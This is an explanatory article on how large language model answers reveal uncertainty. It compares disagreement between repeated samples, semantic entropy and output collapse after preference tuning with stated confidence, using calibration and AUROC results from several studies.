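# How an AI assistant signals uncertainty: answers that vary between samples and answers that state their confidence

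## Two ways for an answer to show doubt

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on a very large body of writing. Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people ask them factual questions like when a drug came onto the market, who wrote a song, or what a statute requires. Some of the answers are wrong but usually as fluent as the right ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer needs some other sign of how far to trust it.

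An answer can show doubt in two ways. It may change when someone asks the same question again, which suggests that the model has nothing firm to go on. It may also state its doubt, as in "probably 1911" or "1911, about 60% sure". Either sign can appear without the other. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Each reply gave only a date, so a reader could tell that the model was guessing only by comparing the replies.

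### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick. At a temperature of 1, they stay as the model computed them. At 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three tokens become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

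Even at temperature 0, the answer can change from one request to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process users' requests in batches. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

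Developers can mostly no longer choose the temperature of the newest models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* asks developers to remove the setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the guide, always reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has a similar instruction. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that Amazon's cloud service accepts for that earlier model.

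Generating an answer token by token gives every possible complete answer some probability. A model's output distribution for a question is the set of answers it could give, with the probability of each. A sample is one answer drawn from that distribution. A user normally sees a single sample. To learn about the distribution, a researcher has to draw many samples and count them by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) do this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 and having a second model reduce each response to a short answer. This gives a list of distinct answers (Paris, Rome and Berlin in their illustration) with the share of samples for each. Sample disagreement is the extent to which samples for one question differ in meaning.

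How much repeated samples differ depends heavily on training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer, which makes it an aligned model, like the assistants the public uses. The tuning can narrow the output distribution until repeated samples give nearly the same answer, which is called output collapse. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found that all samples fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of the model Qwen3-14B and for 28.5% with the aligned version. An aligned model with little basis for an answer may therefore make the same guess every time.

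### Stated confidence, calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the part of an answer that indicates how sure the assistant is, either as a number or in words. For example, in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025), a prompt requests a confidence from 0 to 100 and the reply is "Answer: 42. Confidence: 80." Words that weaken a claim, such as "I think" or "probably", are called a hedge. An answer with no stated confidence, such as "The theatre opened in 1911", is called a flat answer.

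A confidence, wherever it comes from, can be good or bad in two different respects. The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If an assistant gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level; if only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a right answer and c for the confidence, calibration requires

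Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every level p that the assistant uses. It follows that calibration belongs to a large set of answers. One wrong answer at 90% proves nothing, since one in ten such answers ought to be wrong.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a system's confidence is from its accuracy. A researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose an assistant gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The gaps are 10 and 0 points, so the error is 5 points.

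The same test works on sampled answers. If seven out of ten samples mean the same thing, that 70% share can serve as the confidence in that answer. When such shares match accuracy across many questions, the model has what Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic calibration.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration alone does not make a confidence useful. An assistant that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its reader can't tell which 400 answers to doubt. Confidences also need discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose two right answers have confidences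 of 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 30%. Three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Discrimination is also possible without calibration. An assistant that gave 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1.0, but anyone who took the 98% at face value would be badly misled.

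### Four assistants with the same beliefs

In an invented example that separates the two signs, someone asks a model what year a provincial theatre opened. The model's beliefs are 60% for 1911, 30% for 1912 and 10% for 1921. "Belief" here means only a probability inside the system, which may or may not show in what the system writes. These beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that across many questions with the same split, the first answer is right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%.

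Four assistants hold exactly these beliefs. Two draw an answer at random from the beliefs (the samplers), and two always give the most likely answer (the repeaters). In each pair, one assistant gives only its answer, and the other also states the probability of that answer.

| Assistant | What it answers | Right answers per 100 such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sampler | "1911", "1912" or "1921", with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% | 46 |
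| Stating sampler | "1911, 60% sure", "1912, 30% sure" or "1921, 10% sure", with the same chances | 46 |
| Flat repeater | "1911" every time | 60 |
| Stating repeater | "1911, 60% sure" every time | 60 |

The samplers lose accuracy because they sometimes give an answer to which they assign a low probability. Their chance of being right is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. This is also the chance that two samples agree, so a person who asks the flat sampler twice will get two different years 54% of the time. Three attempts will still all give the same year about 24% of the time. The flat repeater never gives its user any sign of doubt, however often the user asks. Output collapse produces a flat repeater when the assistant also leaves out its confidence.

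Both stating assistants are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in discrimination. Over many questions with this same split, the stating repeater always says "60%", which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The stating sampler reaches about 0.68 because it sometimes gives worse answers, which it marks "30%" or "10%", and those answers are wrong more often. On a realistic mixture of easy and hard questions, the stating repeater would say 95% on one question and 40% on another, so it would discriminate too.

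Real models also show the difference between sampling an answer and taking the most likely one. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) describe a trivia question about who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. Google's model Gemma 3 27B always gave the right answer, John Astin, when the software took the most likely token at each step, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy when the software sampled. Taking the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, but for a short name it usually does.

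### Why samples differ

In the theatre example, the samples differ because the model has only partly learned a fact. Researchers call doubt that comes from missing knowledge epistemic, and this lack of knowledge is hard to train away. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a model that lacks the answer to a hard question tends to spread probability more evenly over the candidate answers.

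But samples can differ for reasons other than ignorance. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. A model may say camel once and scorpion another time, and both are right. Samples can also differ because the question is ambiguous. Taparia and colleagues cite a question about Walter Matthau's "first movie", which could mean his first credited role or his first appearance on screen. Other samples differ only in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and this variation disappears when researchers group samples by meaning.

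The right response to variation depends on its cause. If the assistant lacks a fact, it can look it up or decline to answer. If the question is ambiguous, it can ask the user what they meant. If several answers are acceptable, the variation is not a warning sign. One way to tell ignorance from ambiguity is to clarify the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification reduced variation most for questions its method had labelled ambiguous, and least where the method had attributed the variation to gaps in knowledge.

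Varied answers and stated confidence both become less reliable signs of what a model doesn't know when the question itself is another source of uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, using 539 questions written in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one too vague to answer. A score of 0 meant that a measure ranked good and bad answers at random, and 1 meant that it ranked them perfectly. On single-answer questions, semantic entropy, a standard measure of disagreement between samples, scored 0.589, and stated confidence scored 0.611. The scores fell to 0.429 and 0.262 on questions with several right answers, and to 0.444 and 0.422 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. Questions with several right answers made the models look too doubtful,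 while vague questions made them look too confident. The second error is probably more dangerous for users, who get a confident reply to a question that can't be answered as written.

The two signs are therefore easiest to compare on clear questions with one right answer, where the samples differ because the model lacks the fact. The comparison mainly covers such questions.

Real assistants fit none of the four types exactly. Their internal probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and their stated confidence may have little to do with what they would answer next time. How much does disagreement between samples reveal about error, and how much of that disagreement remains after output collapse? Does stated confidence reveal error any better, and do the two signs agree within one model? What can a reader learn from a single sample, and what do people conclude when two answers contradict each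 other or when one begins with "I think"? Judging which kind of assistant is more honest, and which of the two signs a calibration standard should test, depends on the answers.

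## What variation between samples reveals, and when it stops working

Disagreement between samples is a useful warning only if someone can measure it and if it rises when the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers have a standard way to measure it. Whether it rises at the right times depends heavily on what the developer did to the model after it learned to predict text.

### Turning samples into a number

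Suppose a researcher asks the theatre question ten times at temperature 1. Six answers give 1911, three give 1912 and one gives 1921. The simplest score is the share of answers in the largest group, here 60%. Semantic calibration also uses this share as its confidence.

That share ignores how the other answers fall. A model that splits 60/40 between two years gets the same score as a model that gives one year 60% of the time and four other years 10% each. Semantic entropy takes every group into account. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and it became widely known through Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. If p_k is the share of samples in group k, then

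H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

For the theatre question this gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The 60/40 split scores 0.67, and the five-way split scores 1.23. A collapsed model gives the same answer ten times, so it has one group with a share of 1, and because ln 1 = 0 its entropy is zero. Ten different answers give the highest score possible with ten samples, ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false answers, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The theatre question would score 0.39.

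The hard part is deciding which answers mean the same thing. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which compares each answer in turn with the groups formed so far. A second, smaller language model judges whether two answers entail each other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must accept the other. "It opened in 1911" and "The opening was in 1911" entail each other, so they share a group. "It opened before the First World War" follows from both, but neither follows from it, so it starts its own group.

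Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model's probability of answering 1911 is 60%, the share of 1911 answers in a batch of ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. With 50 samples, it will still typically be off by about 7.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their detector for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they present as only a subset of the false statements that models produce. Many other methods rest on the broader assumption that an answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it consistently. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and writing database queries, and found that it often held.

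### Why a base model's samples can match its accuracy

Even if consistent answers tend to be right, an answer that appears in 70% of samples doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being right. For base models the two percentages are often close, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on how these models learn.

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a base model is overconfident by 10 points, so that when 70% of its samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. If it gives 70% of its probability to that answer and 30% to all the others, its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or about 0.696 nats. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to about 0.673. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to lower this penalty, so it should remove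 any gap between confidence and accuracy that is easy to correct.

The word "easy" limits where the theory applies. A model may begin its answer with "The" or "It", whatever year comes later. To make "1911" less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from that first token onwards, which it can do only if the network already contains some estimate of how likely it is to end up at 1911. The theory therefore predicts calibration where a model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. A model can probably do this for a question about the capital of France, but usually not for a long maths problem, because it arrives at the answer only by working through the steps.

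Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no reweighting of the kind described above would lower its penalty. They also assume that pretraining finds the reweightings that are easy to learn, which is a conjecture with some support from weaker theorems. They tested the condition directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to produce the model's eventual answer to a school maths problem without any working. The models were well calibrated where the add-on could reproduce their spread of answers and poorly calibrated where it could not. Nearly all of the poorly calibrated cases involved written-out reasoning.

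The theory ties a model's confidence to its training text, and that text is not always true. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts their writing well will confidently repeat it too. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore would not expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### What preference tuning and reasoning do to the match

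The main experiment covered more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and dataset. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets and two factual ones, and Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples for each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the aligned models were not well calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

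Qwen3-14B's results on mostly competition-level maths problems show how large the difference can be. The figures are a smoothed version of expected calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer style | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| A single word or number | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| A full sentence | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Written-out reasoning | 0.20 | 0.15 |

For an overconfident model, an error of 0.95 means that its samples nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. The agreement is more surprising than the wrong answers, since few people could solve these problems without working through them. Under the same restriction, the base model's samples agreed about as often as they were right. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 showed almost the same contrast.

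Reasoning has a more mixed effect on calibration than the theory's main claim suggests. It spoiled the base model's calibration but greatly improved the aligned model's, which had been terrible. It can also make models underconfident rather than overconfident. When base models reasoned through school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. A user who treated that share as the probability of being right would have doubted correct answers.

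Calibration also depends on the type of tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version tuned on example answers, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Tuning on examples penalises the model in the same way as pretraining, and the version tuned only this way remained fairly well calibrated. DPO instead raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other, and the DPO version was badly miscalibrated.

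In the theatre example, the flat repeater gets more questions right than the flat sampler, which suggests why training for reward might have this effect. If training rewards only right answers, it will favour the repeater, and the variation that indicated doubt will disappear.

### How far answers collapse

Liu measured how often variation between samples disappears. In the main test, Liu drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, with answers of at most 40 tokens. For 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into a single group.

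That figure depends on a crude grouping rule, which merges answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters. A second rule converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and merged answers whose numbers were close. Under this rule, 79% of questions had a single group. Most of the difference came from 322 questions whose answers varied in wording but not, by this measure, in meaning. Under the entailment test described above, only 6% to 9% of a subset of 200 questions had a single group, compared with 28.5% under the letter-pair rule. This was partly because the test separated answers that made the same point with different supporting details.

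The rate of collapse depends on the rule for merging answers, so rates can be compared only under the same rule. The paper also contradicts itself about how strict the letter-pair rule should be. In the main text, the share of single-group questions rises as the merging rule gets stricter, which is impossible. In the appendix, the share falls from 59% to 28.7%.

The comparison between models is more informative because it uses the same 200 questions and the letter-pair rule throughout. The table shows the percentage of questions with a single group at each stage of training.

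| Model | Base | After tuning on examples | Final aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | – | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | – | – | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Qwen3-14B is clearly the exception. Its base version averaged 9.26 groups out of a possible 10, and its aligned version averaged 3.58. Comparing letter pairs doesn't distinguish a new fact from a new phrase, so some of the base model's variety must be wording, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. For Zephyr, most of the rise came with DPO. Tulu 3 also went through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and it kept nearly all of its variety. Preference tuning can therefore cause collapse but doesn't always, so anyone who wants to rely on repeated samples has to check the particular model.

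Changing how the software samples restored little of the variety. In a test with 50 questions and five samples each, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the single-group rate from 62% to 38%. Taking more samples helped even less. The rate on the full set was 46% with three samples and 40% with ten. Allowing longer answers made a larger difference. When Liu raised the limit for Qwen3-14B from 40 to 200 tokens, the rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, because longer texts share fewer letter pairs even when they agree. Still, collapse appears to be worst for short factual answers, which readers are most likely to take at face value.

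#### What is left when every sample agrees

When all the samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Across such questions, every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This follows from the definition of semantic entropy, and a better grouping method can't change it.

The token probabilities behind an answer may still carry some information. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities can be averaged over an answer, which takes only one sample. On the collapsed questions, Liu found that this average had an AUROC of 0.603, which is better than chance but far too weak for a reader to use in deciding which answers to trust.

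The signal survives tuning because tuning narrows the choice of answer more than the choice of words. Over Zephyr's training, average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, about two-thirds of its starting value. This also helps explain why the signal is weak. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. For example, a model that always gives 1911 as the year a theatre opened may still split its probability between "It opened" and "The theatre opened".

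*Semantic Energy* (2025) tries to get more information from the same source by using the raw scores from which the software computes the probabilities. Liu estimates that its reported gain on collapsed questions amounts to an AUROC of about 0.565. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* addresses the cause instead, by tuning models to give more varied answers so that sampling has variation to detect.

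Collapse explains only part of the poor results on TruthfulQA. Even where the samples formed several groups, semantic entropy scored only 0.572 and token entropy 0.587. The dataset is difficult for any measure of this kind because many of its questions invite errors that appear thousands of times in the model's training data. Semantic entropy based on entailment did somewhat better, at 0.639, in a test with answers of up to 200 tokens from Mistral 7B, which hardly collapses.

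All of these AUROC figures also depend on a small language model that labelled answers as right or wrong. Its labels matched TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77% of the clear cases. Liu, an independent researcher working alone, tested only open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, run in compressed form. The results show that collapse can disable the signal, but not how often it does so in the much larger assistants that most people use.

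### Answers that are consistently wrong

Answers that all fall into a single group can be correct. In one of Liu's examples, the model correctly answered ten times that watermelon seeds pass through the body harmlessly if you eat them. But an error repeated in every sample also produces a single group. *HalluScan* treats low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer has a factual basis. That inference is less safe the more often a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

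Computer code is useful for measuring how often samples agree on a wrong answer, because researchers can compare programs by running them on the same inputs instead of judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled ten programs per task from each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. They counted the tasks where all ten programs behaved identically and failed the tests. This happened on just over 3% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on 10% to 16% of those in MBPP, a set for beginners. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, it happened on 18% to 32%.

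One of the MBPP tasks asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote a program that returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. A human programmer could easily have made the same choice, so some of these failures come from an unlucky reading of a vague instruction.

Richter and Papadakis tested models on versions of the tasks that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. On average, the programs varied more, as researchers had expected, since different samples could follow different readings. But the models also settled on one wrong reading much more often. Between 23% and 55% of the altered MBPP tasks produced ten identical failures. On LiveCodeBench, where the descriptions include worked examples, the changes made almost no difference to the rate of identical failures.

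This limits systems that ask the user a question only when their samples disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1 mini on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, such questions raised the success rate from 36% to 51%, well short of the 76% the model reached with the original descriptions. On 23% of the tasks, the system asked nothing because all its samples agreed on a wrong program.

More samples expose some of these cases. With GPT-4.1 mini on LiveCodeBench, the share of consistently wrong tasks was 52% with five samples, 32% with ten and 26% with 25. The arithmetic behind this is unforgiving. If all the other answers together have probability ε, the chance that k samples miss every one of them is

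(1 − ε)^k

The chance that ten samples all give the same answer falls below 5% only if ε, the chance that a sample gives a different answer, is at least 26%. Ten identical answers are therefore compatible with a one-in-four chance of a different answer next time. Lowering that 26% threshold to 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis put the cost at over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one sample per task. If the model would give the same wrong answer every time, sampling will not reveal the error.

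### Agents that behave consistently

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, choosing an action such as a search, reading the result and then choosing again. Two runs can diverge at each choice, so comparing an agent's runs may reveal uncertainty that comparing short answers would miss.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required them to combine facts from two documents. The models could search for a document, retrieve it or give a final answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which made 8,000 runs. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per question, depending on the model.

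All four models were correct more often on questions where they behaved consistently. The table compares questions on which an agent took at most two different action sequences with questions on which it took four or more. The AUROC measures how well consistency separated failures from successes. The last column gives the share of all questions on which the agent took at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong.

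| Model | Right, at most two sequences | Right, four or more sequences | AUROC | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | 5.5% |

The AUROC figures use whichever measure of consistency worked best for each model, so they are probably slightly too high. Most are still higher than the TruthfulQA figures, and they come from much larger models than Liu's. In the same study, agreement between runs predicted failure better than the agents' stated confidence did.

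Two runs that search for different documents but reach the same conclusion differ in their action sequences but not in their answers, so they would count as variation here but not in semantic entropy. The number of sequences was the best predictor of failure for Gemini 3 Pro, while the spread of final answers was the best predictor for the other three models.

Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because agents vary more and fail more often on hard questions. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average success of all four models, then checked how much consistency added as a predictor of accuracy. It added a good deal for Gemini 3 Pro (a partial correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and accuracy), a little for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.01), which was right so often that its accuracy varied little. This distinction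 may not matter to a user who only wants to know which answers to check, but for Claude, at least, the test gives no evidence that variation reveals anything beyond the difficulty of the question.

On the 36 hardest questions, agents that did much the same thing every time were still wrong more often than right. In 61 cases a model took at most two different sequences of actions, and its answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were marking errors, such as a failure to match "Pasek and Paul" with "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Agents that varied more did worse. When Mehta re-marked the answers by how many words they shared with the correct one, consistent behaviour scored 9 to 16 points higher than varied behaviour in all four models.

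Agreement between runs worked best as a filter. When an agent gave an answer only if three runs agreed, GPT-5, Claude and Llama were right 87% to 88% of the time, a gain of 6 to 14 points over a single run, but they left about four questions in ten unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point. Having the agents vote and always give the majority answer improved accuracy by no more than 2 points, because early mistakes tended to lead several runs to the same wrong answer.

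A software setting can make variation between samples appear to collapse, and the identical answers could easily be mistaken for confidence. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro, more than 99% of its runs were identical, even at a temperature of 0.7. The service ignored the temperature unless the request also included a second setting, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. With both settings included, Gemini was the second most variable of the four models.

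As models become more consistent, checking for variation between samples may also miss a larger share of their remaining errors. Llama was the least consistent of the four models, and only 25% of its errors were on questions where it behaved consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, and 61% of its errors were on such questions.

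## What a stated confidence reveals, and how it compares

A model that gives the same answer to a question in every sample can still state 95% confidence in its answer to one question and 60% in its answer to another. Stated confidence can therefore help identify which answers are more likely to be right even after output collapse has removed all disagreement between samples, provided that wrong answers tend to get lower numbers than right ones.

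### Where the number comes from

An assistant generates "Confidence: 80%" one token at a time, like the rest of its answer, and has no separate measurement to take the figure from. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, points out that developers do not normally train them to do this. Without such training, a model must rely on its general training text, in which people say they are "pretty sure" or "99% certain" for many reasons besides accuracy.

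The stated confidence is also sampled. If a model starts its confidence with the digit 9 70% of the time and with 8 otherwise, two users can get the same answer to the same question, one at "95%" and the other at "85%". The numbers can even contradict each other. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a model may give one answer at 100% confidence and, when asked again, a rival answer at 95%.

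Still, a model's stated confidence seems to draw on some evaluation of the answer, not only on how fluently the model produced it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the number's origin by blocking and swapping parts of a model's internal activity. Information about confidence passed from the answer's tokens to the position just after the answer, and from there to the place where the model wrote its number. This stored information explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

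Stated confidence can reflect something other than whether an answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models a chance to withdraw their answers and found that their confidence separated the answers they kept from those they withdrew better than it separated right answers from wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence can also leave out information present in its internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe, a small program trained to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its forecasts were correct. The probe and the stated confidence separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. The higher stated confidences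 were far too high. Forecasts the model gave at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time.

### Why researchers began to ask for numbers

Researchers first looked for a model's confidence in its token probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after the tuning that followed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported that models tuned on human feedback were very poorly calibrated, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, that adjustment turns a probability of 99% into 86%. It requires the probabilities themselves, so someone who has only ten identical answers can't use it to lower the 100% share.

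Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five aligned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, to state their confidence. They compared this stated confidence with what they called the models' conditional probabilities. Since most of the companies did not reveal token probabilities, they estimated them by drawing ten samples and taking the share of the most common answer. Their result therefore mostly compares stated confidence with sample agreement, although later papers often cite it as a win over token probabilities.

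The table gives results for GPT-4. The ranking score is the accuracy of the answers left after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over all cut-offs. Unlike AUROC, it also depends on overall accuracy.

| Questions | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, stated | Ranking score, agreement | Ranking score, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
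| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.462 | 0.622 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated on all three sets. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the calibration error further, to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Stated confidence was also much better at ranking answers on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat a popular mistake, but its advantage in ranking was small or absent elsewhere. With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, it cut the calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071 but lowered the ranking score from 0.865 to 0.793. A developer would have gotten more accurate percentages from it, but a worse guide to which answers to check.

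Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI measured both signals the following year in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked four OpenAI models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, and separately asked every question 100 times at temperature 1. Accuracy rose with both signals. But all four models consistently overstated their confidence, while for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, how often the most common answer appeared roughly matched how often it was correct.

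SimpleQA makes models look somewhat worse than they would on ordinary questions. It includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence. The researchers also grouped answers by matching their text, so two wordings of the same answer could count as different. That would reduce the measured frequencies and could make overconfident sampling look better calibrated than it was.

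### A few round numbers, mostly high

When models state their confidence as a percentage, they use only a handful of the hundred or so possible values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. On three other datasets it used 11 or 12 values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and so did both models with reasoning switched on.

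The gaps between values matter when setting a cut-off. Suppose a company wants at least 98% of the labels it accepts to be right. With Qwen3-32B's stated numbers, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off raised accuracy to 98.7% but required setting aside 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues filled the gaps by using the probability of every possible digit instead of only the digits the model happened to write:

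confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

If the tens digit is 9 with 70% probability and 8 with 30%, and the units digit is always 5, the result is 87 + 5 = 92%. On the film reviews, this produced 630 different values, and the company in the example would have needed to set aside only 28.1% of the labels. The gain was mostly in resolution. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and calibration error hardly changed.

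Recent models still favour round numbers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on medical exam questions and case descriptions. The probabilities from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol often fell exactly on the boundary between two of the bins used to calculate calibration error. The paper had to specify which bin a boundary value belonged to, because the choice could change the result. Another model, Microsoft-Decision-1, separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but was so overconfident that its calibration error was 0.331.

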